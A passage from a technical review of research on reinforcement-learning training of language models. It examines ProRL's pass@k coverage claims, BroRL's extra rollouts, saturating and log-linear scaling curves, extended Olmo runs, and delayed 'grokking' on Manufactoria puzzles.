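For the puzzles, Wu and colleagues drew curves of pass@k, focusing on tasks that the ProRL team had described as difficult for the starting model. The two models eventually reached the same score on nine tasks. ProRL stayed ahead on three, and the starting model overtook it on another three. Eight of the fifteen are shown here:

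| Puzzle | Starting model, one attempt (%) | ProRL, one attempt (%) | Largest number of attempts | Starting model, all attempts (%) | ProRL, all attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard graph colouring | 12.0 | 96.0 | 2,048 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Dice | 0.0 | 18.0 | 8,192 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| graph_color_vertex20 | 0.0 | 88.1 | 4,096 | 90.1 | 100.0 |
| arc_1d | 1.0 | 4.0 | 2,048 | 57.0 | 68.0 |
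| BoxNet | 2.4 | 9.7 | 16,384 | 34.5 | 49.2 |
| Leg counting | 4.0 | 28.0 | 1,024 | 40.0 | 30.0 |
| Family relationships | 14.0 | 84.0 | 1,024 | 100.0 | 88.0 |
| Power function | 46.5 | 62.4 | 1,024 | 100.0 | 90.1 |

In graph colouring, the model has to colour a set of points so that no two linked points have the same colour. On the hard version, ProRL almost always succeeds on its first attempt, while the starting model needs up to 2,048 attempts to solve every puzzle. Training gained nothing by the four-outcome count, since the starting model could already solve every puzzle, but it made the model much more useful in practice.

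On puzzles with 20 points to colour, the starting model still failed almost 60% after 1,024 attempts, while ProRL solved all of them within eight. Whether ProRL made these puzzles solvable depends almost entirely on how many attempts the starting model gets. It solves 29% within 256 attempts, which makes most of the puzzles look newly solvable, but it solves 90% within 4,096.

Random guessing may explain some of that late success. Suppose a puzzle has 20 links and three colours. A random colouring has about a $(2/3)^{20}$, or 0.03%, chance of being valid, so 4,096 random colourings would include at least one valid one about 71% of the time. If the starting model was often guessing, its high coverage makes ProRL seem to have learned less than it did.

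BoxNet provides the strongest evidence for a lasting gain. ProRL's lead was 12.7 points after 32 attempts and 14.7 after 16,384. On arc_1d, where the model must work out how one row of digits turns into another, the lead shrank from 30 points at 32 attempts to 11 at 2,048, and it might disappear with more attempts.

Wu and colleagues suggest two explanations for these gains. The starting model may be able to do each step but rarely get all of them right in one answer. If it gets each of ten steps right 50% of the time, it completes all ten about once in a thousand attempts, but at 95% per step it succeeds about 60% of the time. Or ProRL may still follow the required format more reliably, despite the corrections. Either could make a puzzle solvable in practice without the model having learned a new method.

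Some of the curves are also irregular. On arc_1d, ProRL's score rose by only 0.1 points between 512 and 1,024 attempts, then rose 10.2 points by 2,048. The starting model's score rose 11 points over the same stretch. On a fixed set of puzzles, each additional attempt should on average add no more than the one before, so the puzzles or the evaluation settings may have changed between these points. The starting model also gained its last 46 points on the dice puzzles after 2,048 attempts, so its full coverage there is less certain than the table suggests.

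### Sampling noise and false successes

Sampling noise probably accounts for some of the 36 gains and 163 losses, but if training had changed nothing, a question that only one model solved would be as likely to be a gain as a loss. The probability of at least 163 losses among 199 such questions would then be far below one in a billion. For AIME 2024 alone, the evidence is weak, because there were three losses and no gains, which would happen by chance one time in eight.

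Yang measured a 2.1-point loss of coverage on competition problems, with the same imbalance: 33 problems lost and about 11 gained. Training can have opposite effects on questions that were equally hard for the starting model. That model solved each of two AIME 2024 problems in 14 of 128 attempts, while ProRL solved one 105 times and never solved the other. If the success rate on the second problem had stayed at 14 in 128, the chance of 128 straight failures would have been less than one in a million.

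Noise matters more for problems the starting model solved only once. ProRL failed to solve 12 of these 27 problems. A problem with a true success rate of 1 in 128 goes unsolved in 128 attempts about 37% of the time, so repeating the evaluation with the starting model would probably have produced many of the same apparent losses. On the other 15, ProRL's success rate was typically about seven times as high as the starting model's.

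Yang found that over 99% of ProRL's attempts at the lost problems ended normally with a boxed answer, so long or badly formatted answers did not cause the losses. More than half of the attempts gave the same wrong answer. Yang also gave ProRL the beginning of a correct solution to a few problems that remained unsolved after thousands of attempts. Even with the first 4,096 tokens supplied, it reached the right answer in only 17% of attempts. On Countdown, by contrast, supplying just the first move had recovered many lost solutions.

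Checking errors also matter more when a model gets many attempts. Suppose a checker wrongly accepts one failed attempt in 10,000. A model that can't solve a question then has about a 19% chance of being credited with solving it after 2,048 attempts, and about 56% after 8,192. Wu and colleagues counted final answers without checking the reasoning, so a lucky guess has the same effect.

Such errors probably favour the starting model, because it tries more different answers. On AIME 2024, its answers had an entropy of 2.15, equivalent to about nine equally likely answers, while ProRL's had an entropy of 1.24, equivalent to three or four. If the starting model succeeded on family relationships partly by trying most of the possible relatives, ProRL could fail to match it without having lost a reasoning skill.

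Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, propose setting a minimum success rate. Their measure, Cover@τ, is the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction $\tau$ of its attempts. If $G(\tau)$ is that share, then

$$\text{pass@}k = \int_0^1 k(1-\tau)^{k-1}G(\tau)\,d\tau.$$

The weights in this average have a mean of $1/(k+1)$. At 8,192 attempts, pass@k therefore depends mostly on whether success rates are above or below about one in 8,000, and hardly at all on whether a model solves a problem reliably. In one of the paper's tests, on probability questions with only 30 different answers, the starting model solved every question within 8,192 attempts. On a harder version, the starting model led the trained models at large k, but its coverage dropped sharply when it had to be right in at least 2.5% of attempts.

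Dragoi and colleagues did not test ProRL, and such a threshold would not remove all of ProRL's losses. The AIME problem that ProRL stopped solving had a success rate of 11% before training, well above 2.5%. In programming, where guesses are unlikely to pass the tests, ProRL v1 still lost 37 questions and gained 16.

Wu and colleagues also checked the changes without having either model produce solutions, by measuring each model's perplexity on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4. On problems that ProRL had lost, its perplexity was higher than the starting model's in every comparison. For Claude's solutions to the lost AIME 2024 problems, it rose from 1.70 to 2.12. On the OlympiadBench problems that ProRL had gained, perplexity fell from 1.65 to 1.38. This suggests that at least some changes reflect a real shift in the model, although ProRL gained only three problems on OlympiadBench.

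Token limits are another source of apparent gains. Yang found that even a 32,000-token limit cut off 7.8% of the starting model's attempts, compared with 0.03% of ProRL's. The starting model might have solved some of the questions ProRL "gained" if it had had more tokens. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026), which includes ProRL v2, also separates finishing an answer from reaching a new one, and finds that training rarely leads to new answers.

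### Larger models lost less

The larger models that Wu and colleagues tested lost fewer questions, but none gained more than it lost:

| Trained model | Gained | Lost | Share of unsolved questions gained (%) | Share of solved questions lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL v1, 1.5B | 36 | 163 | 4.3 | 6.4 |
| ProRL v2, 1.5B | 48 | 175 | 5.7 | 6.8 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 28 | 56 | 4.4 | 2.0 |
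| Skywork-OR1-7B | 26 | 86 | 4.1 | 3.1 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 8 | 23 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 14B | 16 | 23 | 3.5 | 0.9 |

"Unsolved" and "solved" here refer to the starting model's results. For the Phi-4 model, a difference of seven questions could easily be due to chance. The 14-billion-parameter models had fewer attempts and were not tested on LiveCodeBench, so their figures are not directly comparable with the others.

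These results might mean that larger models are better at keeping what they can already do, which would fit Yang's finding that two 1.5-billion-parameter models lost coverage while two 7-billion-parameter models did not. But the models also differed in training data and recipes. Testing whether size was the reason would require training models of several sizes in the same way.

### What the extra thousand steps changed

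ProRL v1 and v2 each solved 2,436 of the 3,404 questions. If coverage keeps growing with training, as NVIDIA says, v2 should have solved more. Compared with the starting model, v2 gained 12 more questions than v1 did, but it also lost 12 more. From v1 to v2, the number solved fell from 1,360 to 1,358 in mathematics and rose from 1,076 to 1,078 on the other benchmarks.

The extra training may still have changed which questions the model could solve, but the totals don't show how many of v1's gains v2 kept. They also exclude Reasoning Gym, so they don't show whether v2 could solve more of those puzzles. A change of 12 questions in each direction is small enough to be sampling noise. On these benchmarks, there is no sign that another thousand steps reversed the earlier losses.

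This is only a weak test of duration, because ProRL v2 also changed the algorithm, the length penalty and the token limit. The comparison also starts at about 2,000 steps, so it can't show whether coverage had fallen further earlier and then partly recovered. ProRL v1's 26 losses on OlympiadBench are not directly comparable with the 61 in Wu and colleagues' 300-step DAPO run, because the DAPO evaluation allowed only 256 attempts per problem, compared with 8,192 for ProRL. The DAPO model might have solved many of those 61 problems with more attempts and no further training.

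## Whether further training steps keep paying

In October 2025, Liu and colleagues, including several members of the ProRL team, tested the value of extra steps more directly than the comparison of ProRL v1 and v2 does. They continued ProRL v2's training from step 3,000 in two ways. One run kept the ProRL recipe, with 16 rollouts per problem, and the other, which they call BroRL, used 512. Both runs used 64 H100 chips and allowed answers of about 16,000 tokens, twice the previous limit.

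### Two continuations from step 3,000

The scores below are average first-try accuracies in percent, based on 16 attempts per problem:

| Training after step 3,000 | Hours | Rollouts generated (millions) | Mathematics | Programming | Reasoning Gym puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| 225 steps, 16 rollouts | 56.3 | 4.4 | 62.08 | 52.26 | 62.10 |
| 535 steps, 16 rollouts | 133.8 | 10.4 | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
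| 107 steps, 512 rollouts | 98.1 | 11.2 | 62.62 | 53.31 | 62.71 |
| 134 steps, 512 rollouts | 122.8 | 14.1 | 62.85 | 53.48 | 62.82 |
| 191 steps, 512 rollouts | 173.8 | 20.0 | 63.03 | 54.20 | 63.09 |

With 16 rollouts, the mathematics score peaked at 62.08 and then fell to 62.02. The 535 additional steps took about 8,600 GPU hours, more than half as many as NVIDIA had used for the first 2,000 steps. They added 0.33 points, compared with about 15 from the first 2,000.

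The other two scores look less like a plateau. Programming rose by 0.26 points in the first 225 steps and by 0.48 in the next 310, a slightly faster rate per step. The puzzle score fell mainly because one of its eleven categories, algorithmic puzzles, dropped from 58.22 to 55.56, while most of the others held steady or rose.

BroRL improved scores more for the time it took than the 16-rollout run did. After 122.8 hours, it scored higher than that run's final results by 0.83 points in mathematics, 0.74 in programming and 1.37 on puzzles. BroRL's final scores are less fair to compare, because reaching them took 30% more time than the 16-rollout run and nearly twice as many rollouts.

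Almost all of BroRL's gain in mathematics came from AIME 2024, a benchmark of 30 problems, where accuracy rose from 49.58% to 57.50%. The average over the other five mathematics benchmarks was 64.1% both at step 3,000 and at the end of BroRL. With 16 rollouts, that average fell to 63.5%. NVIDIA had also used AIME 2024 for validation during the model's first 2,000 steps. The programming gain is more convincing because all four benchmarks improved, by 1.6 to 3.1 points each.

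Liu and colleagues also compared the two runs on each of more than 10,000 problems, after about 140 hours of training per run. BroRL's success rate was higher by 0.0033, or about one more correct answer in 300 attempts. A paired t-test gave $t = 4.84$ and a one-tailed p-value of $6.5 \times 10^{-7}$, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain the difference between these two models. But each method had only one training run, and repeating a run can change the result by more than 0.0033. When Khatri and colleagues trained a different model three times with the same settings, the final success rates they projected varied by up to 0.015 in either direction.

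On a minority of tasks, neither run improved consistently. Liu and colleagues suggest that even 512 rollouts may be too few for some harder problems. Accuracy on game puzzles stayed at about 26% in both runs, while accuracy on cognition puzzles went from 45.9% to 46.3% with 16 rollouts and to 45.5% with 512. NVIDIA's first long run had also done poorly on some tasks in both categories.

### Why unsampled answers can lose probability

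Liu and colleagues explain the benefit of more rollouts with an equation for one update on one problem. The model chooses among options, some correct and some wrong. $Q_{pos}$ is the total probability of the correct options and $Q_{neg}$ that of the wrong ones. A sampled correct option gets reward $R_c$, a sampled wrong option gets $R_w$, and an option that the model did not sample gets 0. The change in the total probability of the correct options is then

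$$\Delta Q_{pos} = \frac{\eta}{N}\Big[(R_c - S_R)\,Q_{neg}A_2 + (S_R - R_w)\,Q_{pos}B_2 + S_R\,(Q_{pos}U_{neg,2} - Q_{neg}U_{pos,2})\Big],$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $N$ the number of rollouts. $A_2$ is the sum of the squared probabilities of the sampled correct options, and $B_2$ is the same sum for the sampled wrong ones. $U_{pos,2}$ and $U_{neg,2}$ are the sums for the unsampled correct and wrong options. $S_R$ weighs the rewards by probability: it is $R_c$ times the total probability of the sampled correct options plus $R_w$ times that of the sampled wrong ones.

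The first term comes from raising the scores of sampled correct options and the second from lowering the scores of sampled wrong ones, so neither can be negative. The third comes from the unsampled options and can have either sign. The update changes an option's score in proportion to $p(R - S_R)$, where $p$ is its probability and $R$ its reward. Since $R$ is 0 for an unsampled option, its score falls whenever $S_R$ is positive, even if the option is correct.

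Take four options, with rewards of +1 for a correct one and −1 for a wrong one. The last two columns give the change in each option's probability, in units of $\eta/N$:

| Option | Probability | Change if only the common correct option and the common wrong one are sampled | Change if the rarer correct option is sampled too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common correct | 0.5 | +0.121 | +0.085 |
| Rarer correct | 0.2 | −0.034 | +0.004 |
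| Common wrong | 0.2 | −0.074 | −0.076 |
| Rarer wrong | 0.1 | −0.014 | −0.013 |

In the first case $S_R$ is 0.3, and the three terms are 0.0525, 0.0364 and −0.0015. The total probability of a correct answer rises by 0.087, but the rarer correct option becomes less likely because the model happened not to sample it. Its probability rises slightly when the model does sample it.

More rollouts leave fewer options unsampled. With $N$ rollouts, an option with probability $p$ contributes $p^2(1-p)^N$ to the unsampled sums on average. Sixteen rollouts miss an option with 5% probability about 44% of the time, while 512 rollouts almost never miss it. But 512 rollouts still miss an option with 0.1% probability about 60% of the time.

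Liu and colleagues also simulated training on a choice among 128,000 tokens, 10,000 of them correct, with between 4 and 51,200 samples per step. Some correct tokens lost probability when there were few samples, but none did when there were very many. A mathematics problem has far more possible complete solutions than there are tokens, so 512 rollouts can keep only the more common solutions from losing probability. The equation also covers a single problem, so it cannot describe how an update on one problem affects the solutions to another.

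Groups of 512 also more often contain both successes and failures, so the share of rollouts that passed the dynamic-sampling filter rose from 41% to 62%. The larger groups kept the chips busier too, which raised generation speed from 36.5 to 72.4 rollouts per second. However, each rollout is no more likely to succeed in a larger group, so 32 groups of 16 are as likely to contain a rare solution as one group of 512.

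It is also unclear whether BroRL improved because it used more rollouts per problem. The gains may instead come from its larger batches. BroRL trained on 128 problems per step instead of 512, but each step used about 65,500 rollouts after filtering, eight times as many as before. Liu and colleagues also scaled the learning rate with the square root of the batch size, raising it by a factor of about 2.8. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, larger batches helped, but varying the rollouts per problem from 8 to 32 with the total batch fixed hardly changed the results. A run with 16 rollouts for each of 4,096 problems would help separate the two explanations, but Liu and colleagues compared only the original setting and BroRL's.

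Liu and colleagues conclude that the plateau came from too little exploration, not a fundamental limit of reinforcement learning. Their experiment supports the narrower claim that another recipe could still improve a model that ProRL had nearly stopped improving. The experiment provides no evidence about coverage, because all its scores measure success per attempt. They argue that pass@k rises when $Q_{pos}$ rises, which is true for each problem separately but not for averages over a benchmark.

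### A curve with a ceiling

To predict when a run will stop improving, Khatri and colleagues fitted a saturating curve to its success rate:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{mid}/C)^B}.$$

$C$ is compute, and $R_0$ is the success rate at the start. The ceiling $A$ is the success rate that the curve approaches as compute grows without limit. The midpoint $C_{mid}$ is the amount of compute that produces half of the total gain, and the exponent $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises around that point.

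Suppose a model starts at 0.3, with a ceiling of 0.6, a midpoint of 1,000 units of compute and an exponent of 1. It reaches 0.45 after 1,000 units, 0.525 after 3,000 and 0.573 after 10,000. The first 1,000 units add 0.15, and the last 7,000 add less than 0.05. With an exponent of 2, the model would already reach 0.57 after 3,000 units.

The curve separates two kinds of improvement to a recipe. Some changes raise the ceiling, while others only bring the model to the same ceiling sooner. Khatri and colleagues measured success on 1,000 mathematics problems that they had held out from the training set. These are some of the fitted values for their recipe, ScaleRL:

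| Version of the recipe | Ceiling | Midpoint (GPU hours) | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 8-billion-parameter model | 0.610 | 2,542 | 1.92 |
| 8 rollouts per problem, same total batch | 0.585 | 2,542 | 2.44 |
| 32 rollouts per problem, same total batch | 0.595 | 2,936 | 2.07 |
| Batch size of 2,048 instead of 768 | 0.645 | 10,909 | 1.70 |
| Token limit of about 32,000 | 0.645 | 11,272 | 1.89 |
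| Larger model (Llama-4 Scout) | 0.710 | 4,242 | 1.65 |

Khatri and colleagues treat differences of up to 0.02 in the ceiling as noise, based on their three repeated runs. Larger batches, longer answers and a larger model raised the ceiling by more than that. Larger batches and longer answers also more than quadrupled the GPU hours needed to reach the midpoint, so in a short run they would have looked like mistakes.

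For other choices, the effect depended on the rest of the recipe. Calculating the final token probabilities at higher precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in an early version. Replacing *DAPO*'s objective with either CISPO or GSPO also raised it considerably, and so did dropping problems that the model had nearly mastered. But when the researchers removed one component at a time from the finished recipe, in runs of 16,000 GPU hours, all the ceilings stayed within the margin of error. The removals mainly changed the speed. Going back to *DAPO*'s objective, for example, lowered the exponent from 2.01 to 1.77. The method of averaging the loss over tokens, the normalisation of advantages and the length penalty also mainly affected speed.

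The 100,000-GPU-hour run is the strongest evidence for this kind of forecast. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half of the run, and the second half followed it closely. According to the fitted values, the model had made 93% of its possible gain after 50,000 GPU hours, and doubling the compute raised that to 98%.

A ceiling in this sense applies only to one model, one recipe and one set of training problems. It limits average first-try success, not coverage. The held-out problems came from the same collection as the training problems. In runs with small batches, scores on outside benchmarks stopped improving early while the held-out score kept rising, so a rising held-out score does not guarantee that extra steps are still helping elsewhere.

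The estimate of the ceiling also depends on the choice of curve. A power law that Khatri and colleagues fitted to the same run between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU hours put the ceiling at 1.0. Starting the fit at 5,000 hours lowered that to 0.74. The saturating curve gave 0.645 in both cases, and the run did flatten out near 0.65. A shorter run would have made it much harder to tell which forecast was right.

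### A straight line on a logarithmic scale

Several groups in 2026 fitted a simpler formula that has no ceiling:

$$R(C) = R_{ref} + b\,\log_{10}(C/C_{ref}).$$

Here $R_{ref}$ is the success rate at a reference amount of compute $C_{ref}$, and every tenfold increase in compute adds $b$ to the success rate. Returns still diminish under this formula, because going from 2,000 to 4,000 steps takes twice as much compute as going from 1,000 to 2,000 but brings the same improvement.

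Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, used it for small language models trained to play chess. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then ran reinforcement learning on chess puzzles for 1,000 to 5,000 steps at four of the sizes. They did not try to estimate ceilings, because most of their runs ended before the curve began to flatten.

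The two formulas give almost the same predictions over a short range. In the earlier example, the straight line that touches the curve at 1,000 units predicts a success rate of 0.502 at 2,000 units, while the curve predicts 0.500. At 3,000 units, the predictions are 0.532 and 0.525. Noise in the evaluation could easily hide gaps of this size. At 10,000 units, the line predicts 0.623, which is above the ceiling of 0.6, while the curve predicts 0.573. A run that ends at 2,000 units can therefore fit both formulas well without showing whether the next 8,000 units are worth running.

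Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the two formulas in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained one copy of Qwen3-14B on 48,000 mathematics problems and another on the same problems plus 5,000 in programming. They fitted both formulas to the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute, to check their forecasts. The forecasts were reliable up to about that point for mathematics and for the average over all benchmarks, but less reliable for programming and planning, where scores moved more erratically.

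The straight line better fit the results of the model trained only on mathematics, while the model trained on both subjects began to level off, as the saturating curve predicted. Training the same starting model with nearly the same recipe therefore produced either pattern, depending on the training problems.

The fitted ceilings were often unreliable. For the mathematics-only model, the fitted ceiling on LiveCodeBench was 100%, although the model scored 35.3% at step 200. For the other model, the ceiling on LiveCodeBench was 48.5% when Cheng and colleagues measured compute in GPU hours but 38.0% when they counted steps. On AIME 2024, the step-based ceiling was 45.8%, below the 46.2% the model had already reached.

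Judging by their step counts, these runs also seem too short to answer this question. At 8,192 rollouts per step, 350 steps come to about 2.9 million rollouts, or about 700 steps of NVIDIA's first recipe. A forecast that holds for twice the compute could have helped predict the results at step 3,000 of NVIDIA's run from step 1,500, but from step 300 it would have reached only step 600.

Cheng and colleagues also proved that both formulas are good approximations over a limited range of training for a simplified model that first picks a strategy and then carries it out. This helps explain why both fit so well, but it gives no reason to trust either one far outside the range of the data. They note that Meta has also reported log-linear gains for its Muse Spark model, but those gains were in training scores and may not carry over to new problems.

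### Larger models that trained for longer

The clearest public example of gains from a longer run is Olmo 3.1 Think, a 32-billion-parameter model from the research institute Ai2. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes how Ai2 first released the model after 750 steps of reinforcement learning and then continued the same run to 2,300. The extension took another 21 days on 224 GPUs and made additional passes over the same training data, according to an Ai2 blog post quoted by VentureBeat. That is about 113,000 GPU hours, seven times as many as NVIDIA used for its first 2,000 steps.

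| Benchmark | Before reinforcement learning | After 750 steps | After 2,300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 76.0 | 76.8 | 80.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| OMEGA (mathematics) | 45.2 | 50.6 | 53.4 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 74.5 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| GPQA (science) | 57.6 | 58.1 | 56.7 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
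| AlpacaEval (quality of chat answers) | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

On AIME 2025, the model gained 1.8 points in the first 750 steps and 5.6 in the next 1,550, a larger gain per step. The gain per step was also larger after step 750 on AIME 2024 and ZebraLogic. Someone judging the run by its AIME scores at step 750 would have underestimated the later gains. Ai2 stopped at 2,300 steps because it ran out of compute, and noted that performance had not fully levelled off.

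But the extra steps did not help everywhere. Programming and science scores hardly changed after step 750, and the small drop on GPQA is within the usual variation between evaluations. Chat quality fell by 4.4 points in the first stretch and 5.1 in the second. The largest gains were in following instructions, and the model's safety score also rose by 14.8 points, so much of the benefit was outside mathematical reasoning, the main subject of the dispute.

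Ai2 did not say the run had plateaued at step 750. The extension is therefore good evidence that a run of several hundred steps can end before first-try accuracy stops improving, but it doesn't test whether a run that has plateaued can start improving again without a change of recipe. The AIME figures are averages over 32 attempts per problem, and *Olmo 3* does not report how many problems the model solved at least once.

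A similar extension of the 7-billion-parameter version was less encouraging. AIML-TUDA's *Olmo 3.1 7B Think* added one more pass over the training data without changing the recipe. Instruction following and safety improved again, but reasoning only "held steady". The smaller model may have been closer to its limit, or one extra pass may not have been enough.

In *Aryabhata 2*, Rastogi, Singh and colleagues (2026) combined NVIDIA's two approaches to train a 20-billion-parameter model for Indian university entrance exams. After a short phase to teach the answer format, they trained for about 5,000 steps with 8 to 16 rollouts per problem and then for about 700 steps with 64 to 128. The average score on four exams rose from 83.0% for the starting model to 88.95%, and the answers became less than half as long. On recent AIME problems, accuracy stayed at 86.67%.

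They did not report scores between the two phases, so the effect of the larger groups is unknown. The last phase also switched to problems that the starting model had failed in all four of its attempts, which could have helped by itself. The 5,000 steps were also small. At 128 to 256 rollouts per step, they total at most 1.3 million rollouts, about as many as in 310 steps of NVIDIA's first recipe.

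### First-try gains without more solved problems

In their chess experiments, Shen and colleagues tracked success over repeated attempts, which was not done for any of these extended runs. They measured both pass@1 and pass@16 during training. Pass@1 kept rising at all four model sizes. Pass@16 jumped early and then rose slowly in the smallest model, which had 20 million parameters, but it stayed almost flat in the larger ones and in some cases declined slightly. Sixteen attempts are too few to measure coverage in the sense used in the original dispute, but the pattern is the same as in the short mathematics runs, here over as many as 5,000 steps.

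Shen and colleagues also used the chess models to compare ways of dividing a fixed compute budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. For first-try accuracy, the best share for reinforcement learning grew with the budget, from 5% to 32% in the smallest model. Once pretraining had produced a strong enough model, further reinforcement learning improved first-try accuracy more than using the same compute for pretraining. For pass@16, more pretraining often worked better.

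## Problems the starting model never solves

Most of the training runs so far improved models on problems they already solved at least occasionally. ProRL's claim about new solutions concerns problems the starting model never solves, where extra steps alone may do nothing. GRPO gets no signal from a group in which every rollout fails. If every rollout in the batch fails and there is no KL penalty, the weights do not change, and the next step only draws more samples from the same model.

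A rare success could give the model something to learn from, but even long runs make few attempts at any one problem. NVIDIA's first 2,000 steps averaged roughly 60 rollouts per problem, so the model needed a success rate of about 1.2% on a problem to have an even chance of solving it at least once.

The first signal therefore usually has to come from something other than more training steps, such as partial credit, easier problems, hints or tools. Training can also use the failures themselves, as in the overtraining experiment, which penalised every wrong answer. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, ranked failures instead of treating them alike, and found that failed answers to problems the model would soon solve had more of their uncertainty near the beginning. Penalising those failures more strongly raised pass@256 by 10.0 points on AIME 2024 and 6.6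 points on AIME 2025, which correspond to three and two more problems solved. But a first success is weak evidence of learning, because in one continuation of their training, 120 problems went from unsolved to solved and 116 went from solved to unsolved.

### Puzzles in an invented language

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, published in September 2025, Sun, Cao and colleagues tested partial credit on puzzles adapted from Manufactoria, a 2010 Flash game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots. Each robot carries a tape of coloured marks, and the factory has to accept or reject the robot or, in some puzzles, change its tape. The player has only two kinds of machine. A puller removes the mark at the front of the tape and sends the robot along a path that depends on the mark's colour, and a painter adds a mark at the end.

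These puzzles are unlikely to be in any model's training data. The game's published solutions existed only as images on old websites, and Sun and colleagues invented a text language for the factories. They also wrote 14 new families of puzzles instead of reusing the game's. The logic is less novel, since it resembles the finite-state machines taught in computer science.

The main experiment used a puzzle family called HAS, in which the factory must accept any tape that contains a given sequence, such as blue, red, red, red. The program has to track how much of the sequence it has matched and return to the right point after a mismatch. The starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each. For a single puzzle, 128 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 2.3%. But if the average rate across the puzzles had been 0.023%, there would have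 been a 95% chance of at least one success in the 12,800 attempts.

Sun and colleagues trained the model on 742 other HAS puzzles, with 48 puzzles and 16 rollouts of each per step:

| Training | Reward | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full success only | 1 if the program passes every test, otherwise 0 | Stalled |
| Warm-up, about 100 steps | Share of tests passed | Rose, then levelled off; fewer than 0.01% of programs passed every test |
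| After the warm-up, first 450 steps or so | Full success only | Success rate stayed below 1% |
| After that | Full success only | Success rate rose abruptly to nearly 100% |

The trained model solved all the test puzzles. Partial credit was not enough by itself, probably because a program can pass many tests without doing the task. For example, a program that rejects every tape passes every test that calls for rejection. One of the starting model's failed programs recognised the sequence only at the beginning of the tape. Once all the rollouts for a puzzle earn similar partial scores, they provide little training signal. At a success rate of 0.01%, however, a full success occurs about once in 13 steps, and the stricter reward can then reinforce it.

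### A run stopped at step 300

In the full-success stage, the success rate was still below 1% at step 300, after about 230,000 rollouts, and did not rise until about 150 steps later. Someone who stopped at step 300 would naturally have concluded that reinforcement learning could not teach the model these puzzles, even after a warm-up.

Sun and colleagues call this rise "grokking". The word originally described small networks that memorised their training examples and only much later began to generalise, whereas here the model began solving the training puzzles themselves late in training.

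A model's success rate can rise abruptly after a long period of slow improvement, without a sudden discovery. In the simple model of training that Yao and colleagues use, the score of a rare correct option rises in proportion to its probability, so growth speeds up as successes become more common. If there are only two options and the right one starts with a probability of 0.02%, about 98% of the time it takes to reach 90% passes before it reaches 1%. Its probability increases fiftyfold in that period, but the line looks flat on an ordinary graph. A logarithmic scale, or a count of successful rollouts, would help distinguish slow progress from no progress.

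The wait of 450 steps was long, but it took only about 346,000 rollouts, equal to 84 of NVIDIA's steps and fewer than the 461,000 in Yue and colleagues' main run. That run was therefore long enough for a jump of this kind, but the HAS puzzles all have similar solutions, so solving one can help with the rest. *RL Grokking Recipe* notes that each hard problem comes up less often in a large mixed collection, which weakens the signal further.

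The time before the rise also depends on the training method. When the researchers saved successful programs and added as many as three of them to later groups for the same puzzle, the rise came earlier, but the model then took longer to reach its final level. The rise also came earlier when they showed the model which tests it had failed and let it continue, but training became less stable.

### Replications, collapse and transfer

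Three other runs also had a long wait and then an abrupt rise. One trained a different 14-billion-parameter model, Nemotron-14B, on HAS. Another trained the original model on REGEX, a family of Manufactoria problems about more general patterns, and the third used programs that simulate bouncing objects. In the last two, the starting model already succeeded occasionally, so the abrupt rise is not limited to problems it never solves. A 100-step warm-up also made training on REGEX faster and steadier.

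The REGEX run collapsed when training continued after the model had learned the task. Sun and colleagues conclude that such runs need to be either stabilised or stopped early.

The warm-up did not work on every family. In PREPEND, the factory must put marks at the beginning of the tape, but painters can add them only at the end. Partial scores rose a little and levelled off, while full success stayed at zero. A curve that is flat at step 300 could therefore still lead to a breakthrough, as on HAS, or stay flat.

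The transfer tests used the bouncing-object programs, not Manufactoria, so they don't show whether the HAS skill carries over to other puzzles. The model trained for 300 steps on 6,000 basic scenes of six kinds, including rotating containers, moving containers and gravity. Its success on the training scenes jumped to about 70% near step 200. Results on new scenes varied widely:

| New scenes | Programs that passed every test (%) |
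|---|---|
| Same difficulty as in training | 70–85 |
| One level harder | 50–75 |
| Two levels harder | 15–50 |
| Three levels harder | Below 10 |
| Unseen combinations of two trained features | 60–70 |
| Specially arranged periodic motion | Near 0 |

The improvement on the combinations is the most encouraging result, since the starting model hardly ever solved them. Sun and colleagues suggest that combining skills is relatively easy in programs because the model can join pieces of simulation code without inventing a new approach. In the periodic scenes, an object's starting position and speed make it repeat exactly the same path. The researchers designed these scenes to require a different kind of solution that uses this repetition, and training brought almost no improvement on them.

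### Practice on easier problems

Easier problems can provide a first signal without any change to the reward, but the kind of problem matters. In another Manufactoria experiment, the model trained on basic puzzles and then on one of two intermediate families of similar difficulty, REGEX or COMPR. It went on to master the HAS family only when the intermediate puzzles were REGEX. REGEX and HAS both involve recognising patterns, while COMPR treats the colours as binary digits and compares numbers, so the kind of practice mattered more than its difficulty.

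Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, found the same with a path-finding task. The model receives a list of links in a star-shaped network and has to write the path from the centre to a given endpoint. With ten branches of ten points each, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never succeeded, and training it with an ordinary GRPO-style method brought no improvement.

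Three methods meant to help with rare rewards also failed. One, VinePPO, judges each step of a solution by sampling completions from before and after it. If no completion succeeds, every step gets the same score, so this denser reward still depends on the model already succeeding sometimes. The tests in Manufactoria avoid this problem because they can score a program that fails overall. Another method used a stronger model to help judge the steps. This gave the learner a signal, but the learner's answers often degenerated into repetition.

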